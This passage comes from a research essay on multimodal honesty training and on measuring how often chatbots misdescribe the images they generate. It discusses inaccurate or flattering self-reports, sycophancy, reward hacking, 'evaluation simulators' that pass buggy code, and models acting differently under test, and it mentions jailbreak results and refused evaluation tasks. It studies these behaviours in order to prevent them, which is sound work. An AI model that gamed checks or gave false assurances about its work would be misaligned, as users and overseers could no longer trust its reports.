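| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

The models learned to keep giving the answer they would have given without pressure. They didn't learn new facts, since accuracy on the plain questions never changed by more than 2.5 points. The training includes questions that the model gets wrong, and it learns to stick to those wrong answers too. The method therefore makes a model more truthful only where its unpressured answers are already true.

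The test used new questions but much the same kind of pressure as in training. Irpan and colleagues included some unfamiliar kinds of pressure in a separate experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one test, BCT cut the share of attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but that test mixed familiar and unfamiliar attacks. The model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious (73.1%, down from 98.1%, on one set).

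*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the same idea to lying under pressure, as MASK measures it. AI agents invented and tested training methods for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The best method collects the model's own answers to neutral questions and trains the model to repeat them under pressure, for instance when a user offers a $200 tip for a different answer.

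It also trains on passages with a planted fact. If the passage gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model has to correct it before continuing. If an otherwise identical passage gives Canberra, the model has to accept it. Without the accurate passages, the model could learn to contradict everything it reads.

Chen and colleagues report how much of the gap to perfect honesty a method closes:

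Share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The best method closed 82% of the gap to full honesty, averaged over three parts of MASK. For a model that was honest in 40% of cases, that would mean reaching about 89%. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the best of roughly 150 attempts. The model's score for following instructions also fell by between 9.5 and 12 points, and the researchers' check for lost abilities was too coarse to reject a drop of that size.

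The improvement extended to another benchmark of deception, to a model 4.5 times larger, and to audits in which an AI model improvises new scenarios in conversation. But a higher MASK score didn't always bring a better audit result. On the audits' scale from 1 to 10, where lower is more honest, a method near the bottom of the MASK ranking scored 8.1, a method near the middle 5.4 and the top method 5.7. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error, so the audits didn't detect the progress that MASK showed between them.

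All of these tests concern lying under pressure. Chen and colleagues treat lying on instruction as a separate mechanism, and chose their tests on the assumption that a remedy for one may not work for the other. If honesty training may not carry over between two such similar kinds of lying, it is bold to assume that training a model to match its captions to its pictures will make it lie less.

One experiment suggests that different kinds of falsehood share something inside a model. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) describes edits that remove a small set of a model's weights, chosen using example texts. Researchers then ordered five small edited models to state falsehoods. Edits based on falsehoods presented as mistakes reduced the rate of lying by 18.3 percentage points on average, more than edits based on orders to lie (13.5 points). Edits based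 on truthful paraphrases made no difference.

A false caption is also a falsehood that looks like a mistake, so this result is mildly encouraging. But the effect ranged from 39.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.1 points for Gemma-3-4B, and the test measured only whether models followed instructions to lie.

### When consistency strengthens a fault

Irpan and colleagues warn that their method assumes a model behaves well when nobody is pressing it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They deliberately gave 108 open models one of four faults, applied seven kinds of consistency training, and counted how often each fault became less common:

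| Fault | Example | Runs in which training reduced it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow bad training | Harmful advice on many subjects after lessons in risky investing | 72 |
| Reward hacking | Writing code that passes only the known tests | 63 |
| False shortcuts | Judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions the ambiance | 50 |
| Sycophancy | Confirming a user's wrong arithmetic | 25 |

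Sycophancy usually got worse in Africa and Mani's experiments. ACT raised it by an average of 18.8 percentage points, although it had reduced sycophancy in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before this training. Irpan and colleagues' models mostly gave good answers to plain questions, so training for consistency spread those answers. The sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to plain questions. The effect also varied by type of model. For two sizes of Llama, the average increase was 19.8 points in the raw versions and close to zero in versions already trained on human feedback.

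They also offer a rule for predicting the direction. Suppose a model produces several answers and trains on the one with the highest score *s*. Let

η(s) = Pr(the answer has the fault | its score is s)

Selection makes the fault more common if η rises with the score and rarer if η falls. For a reward based on text-image agreement, the fault would be a false sentence and *s* the agreement score. Before training, a developer could have people check a few hundred sentences at different scores. If the highest-scoring pairs are often consistent errors, in which the image matches a false sentence, the training will make such errors more common.

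In Africa and Mani's own runs, η was nearly flat, so the choice among answers can't explain most of what they saw. They think the change in the kind of training text mattered more. Sycophancy may be an exception. Training on a single unselected answer to each prompt left it almost unchanged (−0.7 points), while training on answers the model had first revised raised it by 7.8 points. All the faults were artificial, which limits what we can learn from them about ordinary models.

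### Why rewarding true answers can produce a dishonest model

If agreement is a risky thing to reward, truth seems the obvious alternative. Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable system that knows enough about its surroundings is honest exactly when it is truthful, which makes rewarding true answers look like a safe way to produce honesty. Their main result is that it isn't. The argument runs as follows:

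1. Developers can reward only what an evaluator, human or automatic, judges to be true.
2. A model can earn the full reward by reporting its own best guess. It can also earn it by predicting what the evaluator will accept, which makes it an *evaluation simulator*.
3. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, both strategies give the same answers and earn the same reward.
4. After training, the model meets questions that the evaluator would get wrong. There the honest model gives its best guess, and the simulator gives the evaluator's mistake.
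5. Training that depends only on the model's behaviour has no way to prefer one to the other, so it may produce either.

Their example is a model that judges whether computer code is correct, with human engineers marking its answers. Even if the engineers mark every training example correctly, the model may later see code with a bug too subtle for them to notice. An honest model would report the bug, while a simulator would approve the code.

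If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern that a model can learn, the simulator gets more reward than the honest model, and any model that maximises the reward will be a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the theorem shows only that a simulator is possible, not how likely it is. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers.

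A reward for agreement between text and images is weaker still, because nothing in it refers to the outside world. A model that makes the same error in both gets the full reward, and a better evaluator of agreement wouldn't change that. Even for a sentence about the picture itself, the reward favours the truth only if the system that reads the picture reads it correctly. If that system regularly merges overlapping people into one, the model can learn to predict the mistake, which favours a simulator over a model that reports what the picture shows.

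Rewarding a model for writing what it sees, as judged by its own reading of the picture, would reward honesty about the picture even when the model miscounts. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it was the match with belief that carried over. But most of the methods in the previous section keep the text fixed and train the model to draw a matching picture, so the model gets no practice in reporting what it drew.

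### The case for and against transfer

The best argument for transfer is that checking a picture and checking other work both involve consulting evidence before making a claim. A model does this when it looks at its drawing before describing it, and an agent does it when it reopens a file before reporting on it. If training strengthens that step, and not just the ability to count people, it could reduce false reports of all kinds, but no experiment has tested this.

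There is better evidence for training models to admit faults. After GPT-4.1 was trained to confess wrong answers in a quiz, it also confessed secret objectives in long tasks, a shift at least as large as the one from pictures to file reviews. However, this evidence is for training on admissions, and a model rewarded for making its text and images agree can earn the reward without ever having a mismatch to admit.

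Several results suggest that the gains would stay narrow. Even a single fact may not transfer from one medium to another. In *Multimodal View Training* (2026), models that had learned a changed fact through text gave it in 96.0% of cases when the question came as text, 37.5% when it came as speech and 7.4% when it came as an image. Training through all three raised every figure above 99%, so the gap can be closed, but only by training on each medium. A habit might transfer more easily than a fact.

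Training on a single measure can also produce a narrow skill on text tasks. One of Chen and colleagues' experiments aimed to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in documents. A method developed on one benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on another, and it made the model worse on a third.

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, found something similar for six methods that make models invent fewer things when describing images. These methods change how a model writes its answers and involve no training. The models made fewer false statements, but they also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there. They didn't reliably improve at other visual tasks, so an effect on tasks without images seems doubtful.

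Transfer could also be harmful. A model rewarded for satisfying a checker might learn to write whatever the checker accepts. In a file review, the same habit would produce a report that looks complete whether or not it is, which honesty training should prevent.

Training a model to admit when its text and images don't match may also make it more honest in other ways, though the main evidence comes from one text-only experiment on one model. There is little reason to expect the same from only rewarding the model when its text and images agree.

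### An experiment that would decide the question

Charts would suit such an experiment because they can be described in precise sentences such as "Sales peaked in March". A researcher could have an open unified model draw several thousand charts, then train copies of the model to write about them. Every copy would use the same charts and the same number of training steps. Since the copies would be trained only on writing, better drawing couldn't explain the results.

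Suppose the model reads a chart as peaking in March when it really peaks in April, and has written "March". The groups would then treat the same case differently:

| Group | What earns the reward | What the model learns in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A sentence that matches the model's own reading of the chart | To write "March" |
| Accuracy | A sentence that matches what the chart shows | To write "April" |
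| Admission by belief | An honest answer to "Is your sentence right?", judged by the model's own reading | To say "Yes" |
| Admission by fact | A correct answer to the same question | To say "No" |
| Control | Nothing; the model trains on its own unselected sentences | To write "March", as before |

The control is needed because Africa and Mani found that training on a model's own unselected answers can change its behaviour. About half of the sentences in the admission groups should be correct, or the model could succeed by always saying "No".

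People would have to read the charts for the accuracy group and for admission by fact, because a program has a record only of what a chart was supposed to show. Charts with deliberate errors would be cheaper but a poor substitute. In the chart experiment by Wang and colleagues, training taught the model to spot edited details but did not help it find more of its own errors.

After training, each group would take four tests:

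1. Describe new charts, with people checking the sentences.
2. Answer MASK-style questions in text, scored separately for lies and for mistaken beliefs.
3. Report on work without images. The model might have to review ten short documents, of which three fail to open, and then write a summary for the user. An honest summary mentions the missing three.
4. Answer ordinary questions, to find out whether the model now makes fewer specific claims or refuses more often.

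The test would need about 1,470 questions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of lying from 40% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level. Each group also needs several training runs, because results can vary widely between runs. Africa and Mani used five for most of their models. The researcher should repeat the comparison with a model that already overclaims, in case agreement training helps honest models but entrenches overclaiming in others.

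The possible results have different meanings:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The agreement group improves on charts and nowhere else | It learned a narrow visual skill |
| The agreement group lies less than the control and reports the missing documents more often | A habit of checking carries over |
| The accuracy group has fewer mistaken beliefs but lies as often | It gained knowledge without gaining honesty |
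| Admission by belief beats admission by fact outside charts | The text-only result extends to images |
| The agreement group's sentences improve by its own reading but not by people's | It learned to satisfy its own checker |

If Li and colleagues' finding extends to images, training on admission by belief should help most on the text-only tests. It might still fail because their model had learned to give false answers deliberately, whereas a model that draws the wrong bar has usually made a mistake. Training a model to admit mistakes may do little to teach it to admit deliberate falsehoods.

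## How mismatch could be measured across many models and outputs

An evaluator could estimate how often chatbots misdescribe their own pictures by collecting ordinary replies from many systems and having software check the claims in them. People would then check some of the same replies to find out how often the software is wrong.

### From a request to a verdict

Suppose a user asks for a bake-sale poster with six cupcakes, one of them blue. The chatbot sends a poster with the text "Here's your cheerful poster! It has six cupcakes, one of them blue." The poster shows only five. An evaluation would handle this request and thousands of others as follows:

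1. Collect realistic requests for many kinds of picture.
2. Send each request through the ordinary product and save the whole reply, including every picture, the text before and after it, the date and the settings.
3. Have a language model extract the accompanying claims and split them into atomic facts, as Wang and colleagues did with photographs in XTC-Bench. Here the claims are "six cupcakes", "one is blue" and "cheerful".
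4. Drop the claims that nobody could check, such as "cheerful".
5. Have a checker test each remaining claim against the picture without seeing the request. Test the picture against the request separately.
6. Send a random subset of the replies to people, including replies in which the checker found nothing wrong.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on which requests are tested. *ImagenWorld* (Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,600 requests, 100 for each combination of six tasks and six topics. The 14 models tested did well on artworks and photorealistic pictures but struggled with screenshots and information graphics, so a test made up mostly of artworks would find fewer failures. Covering topics equally reveals these differences, but people request some topics more often than others. To estimate the failure rate in everyday use, an evaluator has to weight each topic by how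 often people ask for it.

Some claims are checkable in principle but not in a particular picture. If a napkin hides part of the tray, nobody can tell whether it holds six cupcakes. *ImageRSI* (2026) usefully treats a visible contradiction as a failure but marks a count as "unknown" when something in the picture hides it. The evaluator should publish the share of unknowns, because a checker could otherwise look accurate by marking the hard pictures "unknown".

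People should label replies without seeing the checker's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend items missing from a catalogue, the labelling form showed the automatic verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes people more likely to agree with it. One label may be enough for simple pictures. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), two researchers labelled the same 100 pictures of common objects and agreed on 98. Sani and colleagues, whose requests were more open-ended, had three people label each picture.

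### Scoring the reply as well as the picture

The poster with five cupcakes could come with very different replies:

| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| "I drew five cupcakes, one fewer than you asked for." | Admitted |
| "Here's your poster!" | Not mentioned |
| "Your poster has six cupcakes." | Declared correct |

A benchmark that scores only the picture would record the same failure each time, even though the first reply lets the user ask for another poster and the last gives the user a reason not to count. Smyth and colleagues made a similar distinction for agents that skipped files.

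Let *F* be the number of pictures that fail the request. If the replies admit *A* of these failures, don't mention *S* and declare *D* of the pictures correct, then

Admission rate = A / F

Silence rate = S / F

False assurance rate = D / F

The three rates add up to 1. In an invented comparison, two systems each answer 1,000 requests:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed pictures | 200 | 100 |
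| Admitted | 120 (60%) | 5 (5%) |
| Not mentioned | 40 (20%) | 15 (15%) |
| Declared correct | 40 (20%) | 80 (80%) |

System 2 fails half as often, but it gives twice as many users a false assurance.

A reply that admits one fault but denies another should count as "declared correct", because it still gives the user a false assurance. The evaluator also needs a *false admission rate*, the share of good pictures that are described as wrong in the replies, because a system could otherwise get a perfect admission rate by describing every picture as wrong.

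A language model can sort the replies, but it shouldn't have to read the picture at the same time. Smyth and colleagues gave their judge the agent's report and a list of the files it had opened, not the full record. For pictures, the judge would get the reply and a list of the requirements the picture failed.

A reply can also misdescribe a picture that fits the request, for example by saying a poster has seven cupcakes when it has the requested six. The overall *mismatch rate* is therefore the share of all outputs in which the reply makes at least one false claim about the picture, whether or not the picture fits the request.

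### Correcting for the checker's errors

Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs (5%) contain a mismatch, and the checker catches 90% of mismatched outputs and wrongly flags 3% of correct ones. It flags 450 of the mismatched outputs and 285 of the 9,500 correct ones, or 735 in all. An evaluator who published the raw figure would report a mismatch rate of 7.35%, almost one and a half times the true rate.

To recover the true rate *r*, let *p* be the share of outputs flagged, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate. The flagged outputs are either real mismatches or false alarms:

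p = s · r + f · (1 − r)

Solving for *r* gives

r = (p − f) / (s − f) = (0.0735 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.05

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. After the correction, 285 of the 735 flags are still false.

The correction also depends on good estimates of *s* and *f*, which come from the replies that people label. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments, using error rates from 164 labelled pairs. The checker's sensitivity was 87.1% and its false alarm rate was 3.2%, close to the figures in the example. But the false alarm rate was based on three errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The researchers allowed for this uncertainty in their published intervals.

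In the invented evaluation, 7.35% of outputs were flagged. Correcting for a false alarm rate of 1% would give a mismatch rate of 7.1%, but correcting for a false alarm rate of 9% would give a negative rate, which is impossible. This happened in the study of recommendations, where, for one catalogue, an error rate was estimated from only three labelled examples and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

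Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Without their small-sample adjustments, the variance is

Var(r) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where *n* is the number of outputs the software checks, and people have labelled *m*₀ correct and *m*₁ mismatched ones. If people label 600 random outputs, about 570 will be correct and 30 mismatched. The estimate is then 5%, give or take 1.75 percentage points, and about three-quarters of the variance comes from the false alarm rate.

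Counting the mismatches in those 600 outputs would give almost exactly the same margin, so the checker has added almost nothing to the estimate. This is a common problem. When Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges of chatbot answers, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any of them. A judge did help on an easier benchmark.

Combining the two sources works better. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a method that starts from the share of mismatches people found in their subset, *h*, and adjusts it:

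r = h + λ(p − p_h)

Here *p_h* is the share of the same subset that the checker flagged, and λ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If the checker flagged a smaller share of the subset than of the whole collection, the formula raises the estimate. In the example, the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about twice as many of them.

### Replies with many claims

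So far, the 3% false alarm rate has applied to a whole output. If it applies to each claim instead, a correct reply with 12 claims escapes a false flag only if the checker is right 12 times in a row. Assuming independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31

About 31% of the 9,500 correct outputs would be wrongly flagged. Those 2,900 outputs are nearly six times the number of real mismatches.

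Errors probably cluster on confusing pictures, which would bring the share below 31%. The evaluator therefore has to measure the error rate for whole outputs as well as for single claims. *KnowVis* (2026) measured both when it compared its judge with people on 480 pictures from six image models.

Real errors also add up across the claims in an output. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters found Qwen-Image drew 85.3% of individual details correctly but got every detail right for only 35.8% of prompts. A system that writes long replies will have a higher mismatch rate per output than one that writes short replies, even if its claims are equally reliable. The evaluator should therefore publish the rate per claim too.

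A second checker could examine each claim the first one flags. If each had a 3% false alarm rate and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag only about 1% of correct outputs with 12 claims. But they would catch a single false claim 81% of the time, down from 90% with one checker. Real checkers also often make the same errors, so the independence assumption may not hold.

### Checkers that fall behind

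A checker can become less accurate without changing, because the pictures change. GenEval, which supplied several of the training results described earlier, relies on an object detector that learned from photographs. It matched people's verdicts on 83% of pictures when it came out in 2023. Kamath and colleagues later collected more than 23,000 human judgments of pictures from eight image models:

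| Image model | Correct according to GenEval (%) | Correct according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval scored BAGEL 3.4 points above Gemini, but human raters scored it 5.4 points below. The detector was trained mostly on dining tables viewed from above and surrounded by chairs or people, and it missed the table in BAGEL's picture. Kamath and colleagues call this problem *benchmark drift*. In a test of mismatch, it could raise the false alarm rate and make the best new systems look the least reliable.

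Newer checkers also become outdated. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of a vision-language model, and each agreed less with people about pictures from image models released after it. Asking about one detail at a time reduced the decline. Replacing an old checker may help. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected, though people didn't confirm its verdicts.

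The main remedy is to remeasure the checker's error rates for every new image model. Planted mismatches can give an earlier warning. The evaluator takes a new picture with a description that people have confirmed and changes "six cupcakes" to "seven". The checker should flag the altered sentence and accept the original. Smyth and colleagues validated the defects they planted in files in a similar way. They confirmed that a model reported each defect when given the relevant files and stopped reporting it once they had removed it.

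Planted mismatches can be easier to catch than real ones, as in the training experiment with charts. They work well for tracking a checker's performance over time, but the sensitivity used in the correction should be measured on real errors.

People's standards drift as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of language models that hadn't changed. For 17 of 18 models, voters became significantly more likely to call both answers bad, and the average rise was 1.4 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend for the other unchanged models reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. An evaluator can correct for drift in the same way by mixing some old replies into every new round of labelling.

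### Checkers related to the system they test

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had language models from four families compare written answers. No model judged its own answers, but each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges.

The measured size of this bias depends a good deal on how an evaluator calculates it. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families made the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers gave both judges a bias of 7.6 points.

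The evidence of favouritism is weaker for pictures. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) found none when GPT-4o and Gemini judged edits made by their own companies' models, and Gemini was stricter with edits from its own company's models. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave different scores but ranked the image models in the same order.

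A company's self-check may distort the measurement more if it resembles the evaluator's checker, because the company has already removed the pictures that this kind of checker rejects and the remaining errors are the ones it tends to miss. Bhatnagar had a vision-language model pick the best of 16 pictures from one image model, and compared its picks with single pictures from a version of the image model with extra training. People judged the picks correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the single pictures. A judge similar to the picker showed no difference, while a detector similar to the one used in the extra training showed a difference almost twice as large as the one people found.

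The evaluator should use checkers from at least two model families, excluding the family of the system under test, and have people label replies from each system separately. Applying the checker's error rates on one system to another can reverse a comparison. Suppose system A has a mismatch rate of 5% and system B has 4%. The checker catches 90% of mismatches in both, but its false alarm rate is 3% for A and 6% for B. It therefore flags 9.36% of B's outputs. Correcting this with A's error rates gives (0.0936 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 7.3%, which makes B look worse than A. Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in a comparison of two language models on biology questions.

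### Systems that avoid specific claims

Generic replies lower a system's mismatch rate, so the evaluator also needs a measure of how much the replies tell the user:

Informativeness = requirements the reply specifically reports on / all checkable requirements

For the bake-sale poster, "It has six cupcakes, one of them blue" scores 1 for informativeness, even though part of it is false, and "Here's your poster!" scores 0. A system with few mismatches and low informativeness has mostly avoided making claims about its images that could be checked.

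Asking a judge for a single grade would make the two measures hard to separate. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that judges often preferred the more informative of two answers about an image even when it was wrong. In one example, the question was about a park's name, which the image didn't reveal. The judge chose an answer with an invented name, although the same model said the name couldn't be determined when asked directly. Zou and colleagues measured informativeness without showing the image, so that accuracy couldn't influence the score. The same precaution would work for accompanying claims.

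The evaluator can also ask every system the same follow-up question, "Which parts of my request does the picture get right or wrong?" A question this specific is harder to answer vaguely. The evaluator should score these answers separately from what the systems say unprompted, because many users will never ask.

### Systems that behave differently in a test

A system might check its pictures more carefully when a request looks like part of a test. Smyth and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what graders appear to reward. To keep their tests realistic, they ran the commercial models in the companies' own software and kept the requests neutral.

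An evaluator could use ordinary accounts, mix well-written requests with vague or misspelled ones, and replace the requests after every round. Comparing the test results with everyday use would be a stronger safeguard. If similar requests from ordinary users lead to many more mismatches, the test may be missing something, though different settings could also explain the gap.

In a pipeline system whose language model receives the finished picture, the company's engineers can plant a mismatch inside a normal conversation. For example, they can swap the poster with six cupcakes for one with five before the language model sees it. If the reply still describes six, the model either ignored the picture or miscounted. Nothing in the request suggests a test, and the engineers know the right answer without a checker.

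### What the evaluation would cost

Prices vary by company and change often, so this budget assumes 5 cents for a reply with a picture, 0.2 cents for each call to a language model or checker, and $25 for an hour of a person's time. Each reply contains four checkable claims, and two checkers test each claim. Two people review the same 60 of every 1,000 replies, each spending three minutes per reply.

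| Item | Calculation | Cost per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with pictures | 1,000 × $0.05 | $50 |
| Extracting claims | 1,000 × $0.002 | $2 |
| Automatic checks | 8,000 × $0.002 | $16 |
| Labels from people | 6 hours × $25 | $150 |
| Total | | $218 |

Paying people accounts for about two-thirds of the cost. Having them check all 1,000 replies would cost $2,500 for their time alone. Open image models can need little computing time. Bhatnagar generated 258,048 small pictures in about 100 hours of processor time on A100 chips, or about 23 minutes per 1,000 pictures.

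The budget spreads the cost of 600 labelled replies across an assumed 10,000 outputs per system. An evaluator who collected only 1,000 outputs would still need about 600 labels for a similar margin of error, and the cost per thousand outputs would rise to $1,568. Testing 20 systems at 10,000 outputs each would cost $43,600, including $30,000 for labels.

### Who should run it

| | Company test | Independent test | Live traffic |
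|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Chosen by the company | Chosen by the evaluator | Real ones from users |
| Access to hidden prompts and settings | Yes | Usually no | Yes, for the company |
| Comparison between companies | Difficult | Straightforward | Possible with shared rules |
| Main weakness | The company can withhold bad results | The requests may not match everyday use | Requests and pictures may be private |

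A company could make its test more credible by publishing the plan before running it. Before generating any test pictures, Bhatnagar fixed the main choices, including which one comparison would count as the main result. That plan was in a private repository, but a company's plan would need to be public for outsiders to hold the company to it.

Independent evaluators can publish results that a company dislikes, but they depend on what the product lets them do. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of Smyth and colleagues' five tasks, which left 40 runs to score instead of 100. An image evaluation should report refusals separately, so that a system doesn't look reliable just because it declined the difficult requests.

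Live traffic is the best source for estimating how often mismatches occur in everyday use, provided researchers count ordinary replies as well as failures. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, in which agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes. That figure is a share of the problems found, so it doesn't show how many sessions contained an inaccurate report.

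Requests for pictures can reveal a lot about users, who may upload photographs of their children or ask for help with a medical image. The company could run the checker on its own systems and release only total counts, leaving out groups so small that someone could be identified. For the human labels, it could ask users for permission to review particular replies, but those who agree may make different requests from those who refuse.

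The company could avoid showing private pictures to reviewers by using error rates for the checker from an independent test. This assumes that the checker makes errors equally often on public and private pictures, and Fiedler's results show that error rates taken from another test can be badly misleading. The company could test the assumption on replies from users who gave permission, at least for the kinds of request those users make.
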